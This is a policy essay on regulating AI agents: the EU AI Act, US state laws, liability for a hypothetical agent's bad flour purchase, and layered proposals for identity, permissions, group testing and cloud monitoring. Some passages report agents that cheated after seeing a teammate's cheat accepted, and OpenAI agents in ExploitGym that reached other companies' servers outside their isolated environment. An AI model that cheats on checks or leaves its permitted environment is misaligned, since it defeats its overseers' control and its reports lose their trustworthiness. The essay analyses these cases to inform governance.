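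Nannini and colleagues find a more basic difficulty with agents that change as they work. A compliant system can need a new assessment after a substantial modification, but it is unclear when ordinary adaptation becomes substantial modification. Suppose the purchasing agent keeps notes and after a few months writes, "The mill is reliable. Accept its offers quickly." Nobody has changed the software, but the agent may now check prices less often than it did in its tests.

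They conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. They advise starting with a complete list of the agent's external actions, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. For the bakery, that list would at least have shown that an agent authorised to spend €350,000 relied on a single source of prices.

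The Act has no separate category for agents or combinations of them. The European Commission says the existing definitions are sufficient, but calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, want oversight to shift towards the orchestration layer. This makes sense in the flour case, because the warning disappeared between the subagent and the lead agent, and testing either the model or the price server alone would have missed the problem. But the orchestrator company could not have seen inside the mill's system, so regulating orchestrators would still leave out half of the negotiation.

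### US states, NIST and Singapore

Laws in California and New York focus on developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The total includes later fine-tuning. The Act's fullest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act also focuses on large developers.

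Gardhouse and colleagues think this approach avoids some of the EU's trouble with classifying systems, because a large developer has duties regardless of what its customers build. But a small company can deploy a very capable agent without coming under the law. California's law also still depends partly on the technology, because it keeps a threshold for training computation. A company that builds a powerful orchestrator out of other companies' models could stay far below that threshold of 10²⁶ operations in its own training.

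These laws would make no difference to the bakery. They might apply to the model company, but not to the orchestrator company, the price company or the mill. They also deal with catastrophes, and California's definition requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority has published a governance framework for agentic AI. Both are voluntary. According to *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), both include monitoring agents while they run, limiting their autonomy, recording who is accountable and ensuring that people can oversee them.

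Voluntary standards can still have legal effects. The bakery could use its contracts to require suppliers to follow them. A court might treat a company that ignored widely accepted practice as careless. If the bakery had kept good records and given its agent less freedom, it might have avoided the loss, or at least been able to show where the warning disappeared.

### How banks deal with interacting models

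Bank supervisors have looked at groups of models for longer than AI regulators have. In 2011, US supervisors issued guidance known as SR 11-7, which told banks to consider the combined risk of their models as well as each model's own risk. Its replacement, SR 26-2, keeps that principle, according to de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues at the Spanish bank Santander's AI lab.

They use a lending example to show why checks on each component may not be enough. Some applicants have a "thin file", meaning little credit history, so the bank is less certain about them. Each of the bank's agents lowers an applicant's score to allow for this:

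score = estimated creditworthiness − λ × uncertainty

Here λ measures how cautious the agent is. Suppose λ is 1 and two groups of applicants both have an estimated creditworthiness of 70. The uncertainty is 5 for the group with a long credit history and 15 for the group with little credit history, so their scores are 65 and 55. If the pass mark is 60, everyone in the first group gets a loan and everyone in the second is refused.

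If each agent in a bank's lending system treats applicants with the same score alike, each passes its own fairness check. The system as a whole may still approve one group more often than another, which shows up only when someone compares the groups' approval rates. Fair-lending law can hold the bank responsible for that difference, even when no single component broke a rule.

A single agent with the same formula would refuse the same people, so the example is less specific to multi-agent systems than it looks. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues concede that it mainly illustrates shared data of unequal quality. Their evidence comes from simulations. The example still supports their recommendation to monitor results across a group of agents as well as each agent's compliance with its own rules. They do not claim that current law requires the monitoring system they propose.

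A bank supervisor could ask a bank how its models affect each other and expect an answer, but no authority has a similar general role for bakeries and mills.

### The argument that existing law is enough

The EU has no separate rules for agents, but several layers of existing law apply to them, according to the law firm Steptoe's *AI Agents Navigating Emerging Risks and Compliance Challenges Under EU Law*. Some people see this as an advantage. Legislators defined "AI system" broadly so that they would not have to amend the AI Act whenever the technology changed. A special law for agents would need a definition of "agent", which even specialists dispute, and companies might redesign their products to avoid it.

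Contract law already covers contracts made by software. Nearly every US state has adopted a uniform law under which two programs can form a contract even if no person reviews what they do. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld automated cryptocurrency trades made at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether one side had taken advantage of a mistake, the court looked at what the software's programmer had known.

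Agency law supports the same conclusion. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot owe the mill anything. A court would most likely treat the agent's acceptance as the bakery's, because the bakery gave the agent the power to sign contracts. This protects the mill, which cannot check how the bakery configured its software, and gives the bakery a strong reason to set sensible limits on the agent.

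Suppliers have reasons to be careful too. The bakery can negotiate warranties, choose a more reliable price service or buy insurance. Tort law may allow a claim against a negligent supplier even without a contract. Product-liability law covers defective software, and regulators of banks, medicines and other sectors can act against companies that use agents badly. On this view, legislators should wait for a clear failure before adding more duties, because companies already spend a lot complying with overlapping laws.

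Some critics of the AI Act accept much of this. Gardhouse and colleagues want legislators to make more use of contract, tort and financial law, and point out that the Act gives individuals no right to sue.

### Who would pay for the flour

The table applies these rules to the flour deal. It assumes that the purchasing system is not high-risk.

| Company | Main duties under the AI Act | Likely position after the loss |
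|---|---|---|
| Model company | Documentation, plus risk assessment if the model poses systemic risk | Probably pays nothing, unless it promised that the model would check prices |
| Orchestrator company | No high-risk duties | May owe the bakery damages for dropping the warning, up to any limit in their contract |
| Price company | None specific to tools | Can reply that it marked the figure "estimate" |
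| Bakery | Must support its staff's understanding of AI | Has to pay the mill and then try to recover the money |
| Mill | The same as the bakery | Keeps the price unless the bakery can prove that it exploited a mistake |

The bakery's best argument against the mill is that the mill knew the price was a mistake. The mill's agent may have had data showing a market price of €400. But a court that followed *Quoine* would ask what the programmers knew, and they probably knew nothing about this deal. A company could then profit from an agent that spots and exploits other people's mistakes, as long as none of its staff designed the agent to do so. A Dutch court would not have to follow the Singapore decision, but it would still have to decide whose knowledge counts.

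The orchestrator company is the most promising supplier to sue, but software contracts often limit damages to a year's fees. With that limit, if the bakery pays €2,000 a month, it could recover at most €24,000 of its €120,000 loss. It might also sue the model company or the price company for negligence, but many courts restrict such claims when the only harm is financial.

Product liability law does not help the bakery. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It lets courts presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But it compensates individuals for injuries and for damage to private property or data, so it does not cover a business that overpaid.

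The bakery would therefore have to prove cause in the ordinary way. The number of careless companies is not the real obstacle, because courts can divide damages among several parties. It is harder to show what the agent would have done if it had seen the word "estimate". The bakery could rerun the negotiation many times, with and without the warning. If the agent makes the bad deal in a share p₁ of runs without the warning and p₀ of runs with it, the chance that the missing warning caused the loss is:

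(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

This assumes that a warning never makes the agent more likely to accept. Suppose the agent accepts in 80% of runs without the warning and 30% with it. The chance is 62.5%, enough for a court that requires something to be more likely than not. If the agent still accepts in 50% of runs with the warning, the chance falls to 37.5% and the claim fails, even though the orchestrator company made the same mistake.

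To run this test, the bakery needs the original messages, the same version of the model and something that behaves like the mill's agent. The model company may have withdrawn that version by the trial. The orchestrator company may not have stored the subagent's context, and the mill has no interest in helping. Gardhouse and colleagues see the same problem in the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents, because that duty depends on establishing a causal link and the relevant information is spread across several companies.

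The bakery at least knows who owned the other agent. In an open network it might not, which is one reason people have proposed giving agents identifiers.

### A loss that no company could foresee

Now suppose that everyone's software works as intended. The price server lists the average of recent deals. Hundreds of bakeries have told their agents to pay up to 3% above the listed price, a reasonable limit for any one buyer. The mills' agents learn by trial and error to ask for exactly 3% more. The listed price therefore rises by 3% after each round of deals:

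price after n rounds = €400 × 1.03ⁿ

After 20 rounds, flour costs about €722 a tonne, 81% more than at the start. Every contract is valid, and every agent stayed within its instructions. A negligence claim normally requires harm that a reasonable company would have foreseen, and each company knew only its own settings. Competition authorities could act if the mills had agreed to raise prices, but they had not.

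Defenders of existing law can answer that people have always caused price bubbles without anyone being liable. A wheat shortage could hurt the bakeries just as badly, and nobody expects the law to compensate them for it. Once the first such case became public, the harm would also be foreseeable, and a company that ignored the danger could be negligent the next time.

That answer is reasonable for flour, because the bakeries would lose money only until someone noticed the price and buyers changed their settings. It is weaker when the first loss is very large, as it could be if the agents were trading shares or electricity. Stock exchanges have rules for this, such as automatic pauses when prices move too fast, and these rules work without proof that anyone was at fault.

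In the flour market, the price company is in the best position to notice the loop because it sees every deal. Neither the AI Act's rules for models nor its rules for high-risk systems would require the company to look for such loops.

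## Proposals for governing systems, agents and the organisations behind them

Laws that cover one model or one use at a time leave nobody responsible for overseeing a whole market of agents, so researchers have proposed rules for the systems built on models, the companies behind them, the agents themselves and the cloud services that run them. Most of these proposals are based on argument or on experience from other industries. Identity checks and permission limits within one company have the most practical support, because companies already use similar controls for staff and software.

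Goemans and colleagues sort the proposals into layers and recommend combining them.

| Layer | Who would act | What they would have to do | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Model developers | Test with better scaffolds and keep testing after release | Developers already do part of this |
| System | Providers whose software adds a lot to a model's abilities | Test and safeguard the complete system | Mostly argument |
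| Entity | The largest AI companies | Manage risk across everything they do | Long use in banking and insurance |
| Agent | Companies that run agents, and the services they deal with | Identify agents, limit permissions and keep records | Mature tools within a company, mostly drafts between companies |
| Cloud | Companies that rent out computing power | Check customers and watch for misuse | Mostly argument |

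They also recommend measures that limit the damage if every layer fails, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

### Testing models after release

A developer that tests a model only before release may miss what a later scaffold makes possible. Finding the most a model could do is becoming too expensive, so Goemans and colleagues suggest asking only what someone with certain resources could get out of it in a certain time. For example, a developer might give two programmers $20,000 of computation and a month to build a system that finds software flaws.

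After release, developers would watch leaderboards, research papers and code-sharing sites for new scaffolds, and repeat the tests when one looked important. They would also try to forecast how much more a model could do with additions. Forecasting is most promising for extra computation, where researchers have found regular trends, and hardest for restricted data that the developer has never seen.

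Competing developers can test models jointly. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, have collaborated on alignment evaluations, which test whether models behave as their developers intend.

The main weakness is that a new scaffold may make a model dangerous after its release. The developer can then add safeguards to the version it hosts, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded. Goemans and colleagues accept that developers will not anticipate everything others might build, which is one reason they want further layers of protection.

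### Rules for companies that build on models

System governance would give some responsibility to companies that build products from other companies' models. Goemans and colleagues would require such a company to test its system and add safeguards only if the system could do far more than its base model. Most of these companies would be exempt, because a product such as a language-learning app adds little to the model it uses. Sakana Fugu might be covered, since it gives customers the combined work of several companies' models.

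It is hard to decide which systems qualify. The Conductor, for example, scored only slightly higher than GPT-5, the best model in its pool, but would look far more impressive compared with the small model its developers started from. A regulator would have to compare each of a great many systems with the best model inside it.

Goemans and colleagues would shorten the list by concentrating on critical areas such as coding, AI research and cybersecurity. The EU's postponed duties for high-risk systems will not be much of a test, because they depend on a system's purpose and not on how much it adds to a model.

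### Rules for the company as a whole

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that US rules for the most advanced AI should apply to large developers instead of particular models or uses. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one.

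They consider training computation a poor threshold. OpenAI's o1-mini, from 2024, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, but its training almost certainly took fewer than the 10²⁶ operations specified in a Californian bill that year. The total is also hard to define. A developer may use one model to write training examples for another, or restart a failed training run from an earlier point, and legislators would have to decide whether that computation counts. They can follow a company's yearly spending more easily.

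Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, whose products can become risky overnight if something fails inside the company, whereas a drug that leaves the factory safe usually stays safe. An AI company may likewise use a flawed model to train the next one or to guard its own computers. Rules for the whole company could also cover internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack, whether or not the model was on the market.

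The proposal specifies whom to regulate but not what they must do. The duties could be as light as publishing safety information or as heavy as the constant inspections at nuclear power plants. Between these extremes, a law could require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or outside auditors for the riskiest decisions.

A company might try to escape the threshold by splitting a $1.5 billion budget among three subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that the split would be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier.

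Small companies are harder to regulate. A company that trains a 7-billion-parameter orchestrator to direct other companies' models, or a person who modifies a downloaded model, could stay far below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer if dangerous capabilities spread this widely, but they argue that the largest developers would still pose special risks. Goemans and colleagues add that licences could protect big companies from competitors and that internal risk committees can become a formality.

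Experience with banks shows that governments can regulate this way, but it doesn't show that doing so would make AI safer. The advocacy group ARI argues for trying it, saying that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years and that no law requires their safety practices to be adequate.

Another version would create a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body with legal powers. The US executive branch is considering one, according to the legal publication Lawfare. In the version Lawfare describes, all frontier developers would have to follow the body's rules, but could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Critics fear that the companies would control the body or that its rules would stifle the industry. According to the article, careful design of the body's governance and the agency's role can limit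 both dangers.

### Tracing one action to a person

Agent governance deals with what agents may do and who answers for them. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) compare it with road safety, which depends on traffic lights as well as trained drivers. Much of their proposal consists of records that outsiders can check.

Suppose the bakery wants to find out how its agent came to pay €640 a tonne for flour. These records would help:

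| Record | In the flour purchase | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | The acceptance carries the lead agent's number | Which running copy of the agent accepted the price |
| Identity binding | A registry links that number to the bakery and its head of purchasing | Who answers for the agent |
| Permission record | The agent may sign contracts worth up to €350,000 | Whether it stayed within its authority |
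| Delegation record | The lead agent told a subagent to find the market price | Where the word "estimate" disappeared |
| Signed message | The price server's reply carries the price company's signature | That the company did label the figure |

An investigator could work back from the contract to the head of purchasing, and from the lead agent to the subagent that left out the label. Ordinary access tokens give only part of this trail, because they can show which account used a service but cannot link a subagent to the agent that started it or connect an agent's actions on different services.

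Reid and colleagues point out that a signed record shows that a company stands behind it but does not prove that the recorded action happened.

Privacy is the strongest objection to identifying agents. A leak could expose a whistleblower or tell criminals which agents control money. Chan and colleagues reply that the people or systems an agent deals with need not see a name. A trusted intermediary could hold it and reveal it only when necessary, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. They also accept that some uses of agents should remain anonymous.

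*How to Count AIs* (2026) goes further than linking actions to people, which it calls "thin" identity. It contrasts this with "thick" identity, which separates agents into lasting units with stable goals. Thick identity would matter if people could not fully control their agents and the law had to influence the agents directly. The article proposes a new legal entity, owned by people, that could hold property, make contracts and go to court. Thin identity would be enough for the flour purchase, and it is much easier to apply to short-lived copies. For example, Anthropic could answer for all 1,000 agents in its second Fermat run without anyone deciding whether they were 1,000 separate beings.

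### Permissions, cancellations and certificates

Permission limits can prevent losses that records would only help with afterwards. Reid and colleagues recommend that each subagent receive only the authority its task requires. The bakery's price-checking subagent, for example, needs to read prices but not sign contracts. Agents should also check their authority before every important action. In one hypothetical example, a buyer cuts an agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation, but the agent checked the limit only at the start and closes a deal above $10,000.

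Shared protocols could let companies cancel contracts their agents have agreed. Before a contract became final, both agents would send a summary of its terms, and each company would have a fixed time to withdraw. A buyer who saw €640 next to the previous price of €400 might stop the deal. If cancelling were free, companies might supervise their agents less carefully, so Chan and colleagues suggest tying cancellation to insurance with premiums or deductibles.

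Permission limits protect the bakery even if no other company uses them. Identifiers and shared protocols help only if the mill also recognises them, so they are slower to introduce.

Outside bodies could also certify agents, for example by confirming that a person reviews large purchases. However, Chan and colleagues report that TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often did no checks, and a 2009 study found that the sites it certified were less trustworthy than sites without a certificate. Careless companies may have the most to gain from a certificate, so someone would have to supervise the certifiers.

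### Agent identity standards in late 2026

By early December 2026, developers had many draft standards for agent identity but no generally accepted one. The subject came up repeatedly at a meeting in San Francisco of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, according to Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*

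*Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes two unrelated proposals that are both called AAuth. One would extend OAuth, a standard that lets a program use someone's account without knowing the password. The other now informs work at the OpenID Foundation, a standards group. An IETF working group is also developing an AI Identity Management System.

Groups outside the IETF are also working on the problem. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) presents the Know Your Agent Operating System framework. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) reports that organisations including the FIDO Alliance, known for its login standards, are building ways to verify agents and obtain human approval. The US standards institute NIST has published articles on the subject, including *Design Tenets for Agent Identity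 Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

*W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) finds less direct duplication than one might expect between the AI standards work of the IETF and that of the W3C, the web's main standards body.

Some payment systems already recognise agents. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026. When an agent buys something with a participating card, the shop, its bank and the cardholder's bank can tell that an agent made the purchase. A card network's operator knows who its members are, but the open internet has no comparable authority.

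The technical parts of an open identity system are mature, but no widely trusted organisation issues identities to agents. Websites had a similar problem until Let's Encrypt began issuing free security certificates automatically. Reid and colleagues think a standards body with government funding might do the same for agents, but none has taken on the job. Such a body would also need a reliable way to cancel identities. Current decentralised systems rely on identities that expire quickly, which works poorly for long-running agents.

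### Where controls stop working

How well these measures work depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers, which the table applies to examples from earlier sections.

| | One organisation governs every agent | Several organisations share rules | No common authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A heating company's four agents | Bakeries and mills on a trading platform | Strangers' agents on the open internet |
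| Tracing an action | The company's own logs are enough | Companies must join their signed logs | Works only if the owners chose compatible standards |
| Stopping agents | The company can stop them all | Each company stops its own, and the platform can pause trading | Nobody can stop them all |
| Testing | The company can test the whole system | Companies must cooperate | A company can only simulate the agents it may meet |
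| Undoing a mistake | The company can often do it alone | The shared rules can provide a cancellation period | The other side may refuse or disappear |

A bakery can see everything its own agents do, but when it joins a platform, they deal with mills' agents that it cannot inspect. The bakery could not find the loop that raised flour prices from its own records. The platform could detect the loop by comparing all the deals, then pause trading. No platform can see all the deals made on the open internet.

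Reputation is also easy to fake there. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers found only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 each. If each agent can leave a review, one owner can post many favourable reviews that seem to come from different customers.

Reid and colleagues see two ways for a company to operate in such an environment. It can give its agents narrow tasks and few permissions, which is safer but makes them much less useful. Or it can let them work more freely, join voluntary identity standards and treat every stranger as a possible attacker. The infrastructure for this second approach is still immature.

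A company may also be wrong about which tier it is in. OpenAI meant to isolate its agents in ExploitGym, but they reached other companies' servers, where OpenAI's controls had no effect. The three tiers help a company choose its controls, but the company still has to test whether its agents can leave the planned environment.

### Testing agents together

Group tests can find problems that tests of one agent miss. The agents Vaid tested rarely cheated when alone but nearly always cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. This is good evidence that group testing works as a research method, but governments have barely used it as a policy tool.

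SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, warned in 2025 that no framework required or enabled AI companies to test their agents together. It proposed secure, neutral test environments, coordinated by bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union or the network of national AI safety institutes. Developers' system cards have reported almost no group tests since then, which suggests that developers have done little to fill the gap.

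Cost is one obstacle to testing groups of models. Ten models can form 2,002 different groups of five if a group may include several copies of the same model. Running each group 100 times, for an hour each time, would cost about $8 million at the AI Village's rate of about $8 per agent per hour. That would cover only one task and one set of tools, and the results would become outdated as models changed. A regulator could reduce the cost by requiring tests only for a few known dangers, such as price-fixing and cheating that one model copies from another, in the combinations that customers use most.

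Evaluation is also one of five actions in a 2026 memo that the Cooperative AI Foundation based on a workshop with the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* summarises them:

- **Identify:** create standard agent identifiers, registries of models and other means of finding out who is accountable.
- **Evaluate:** test how agents behave with other systems, including whether they collude, come into conflict or give in to hostile influence.
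- **Monitor:** watch agents continuously and contain problems automatically, at the speed at which agents act.
- **Report:** identify and report incidents before they grow into wider failures.
- **Incentivise:** use liability, insurance and purchasing standards to reward responsible behaviour.

The workshop brought together 40 experts, and the Cooperative AI Foundation organised a follow-up seminar on who should carry out each action. Who does so matters most for monitoring, because the operator of a system that can stop other companies' agents needs legal authority to stop them. Stock exchanges have this authority over their own markets. Purchasing standards could come sooner, since a government or large company can refuse to buy agents that lack proper logs and permission limits.

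### Watching for misuse in the cloud

A cloud company may be the only outsider able to notice that a customer is running a downloaded model with an unusual amount of computation. Goemans and colleagues describe three measures such a company could take: checking customers' identities, scanning a small part of their activity for signs of misuse, and looking for unusual patterns of computation. They think these would work best together.

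Suppose 100 of a cloud company's 10 million customers are trying to build a weapon. A scanner that flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else will flag about 100,000 customers, of whom only 90 are dangerous. A second scanner, which looks for unusual computation, flags 80% of the dangerous customers and 2% of the others. If the two scanners make independent errors, both will flag about 2,070 customers, including 72 dangerous ones. Investigators could check that many, though they would miss 28 dangerous customers.

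Real alarms would probably not be independent. A legitimate security company might trigger both alarms every day, because it searches for software flaws and uses a lot of computation to do so. Scanning also conflicts with privacy law and customers' contracts, and people can avoid being scanned by using their own computers. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet studied the commercial, technical and legal feasibility of cloud monitoring in depth.

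### The case for keeping the focus on models

Each new layer of regulation would need staff, and regulators such as the EU's AI Office have few. Rules for models are less work for regulators. Large training runs require so many resources that governments can see which companies are preparing them, as Caputo (2025) explains, and the size of a run roughly indicates what the new model will be able to do. The burden of these rules falls on a few large companies that can afford it. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten such developers in the United States.

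Safeguards in a base model also reach many of the products that use it. A regulator that persuades one developer to fix a flaw may protect thousands of customers, whereas rules for systems would require it to find and check each product separately. The Cato Institute says existing government institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate the risks of frontier models. If so, overseeing thousands of companies that run agents could be much harder for them than overseeing a handful of developers.

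This argument is strongest when training determines most of what a system can do. In early 2025, Caputo saw increasing evidence that progress through ever larger initial training runs was ending. Developers have since improved models a lot through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Larger companies still build the strongest models, so rules for developers remain useful, but training computation is a less reliable guide to which models are dangerous.

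Goemans and colleagues reply that their other layers would add to model rules rather than replace them. They concede that some proposals may be unworkable and that critics could fairly call the result a patchwork. They still want governments to prepare now, because rules and institutions take time to build and a serious failure might happen before they are ready.

Their reply is convincing for harms that no test of a single model could reveal, such as the rise in flour prices. It does not settle how a regulator with few experts should divide their time. Permission limits and internal logs would take little of the experts' time, because companies have their own reasons to adopt them. Cloud monitoring or checks on thousands of systems would need permanent staff, so a small trial should come before any general requirement.
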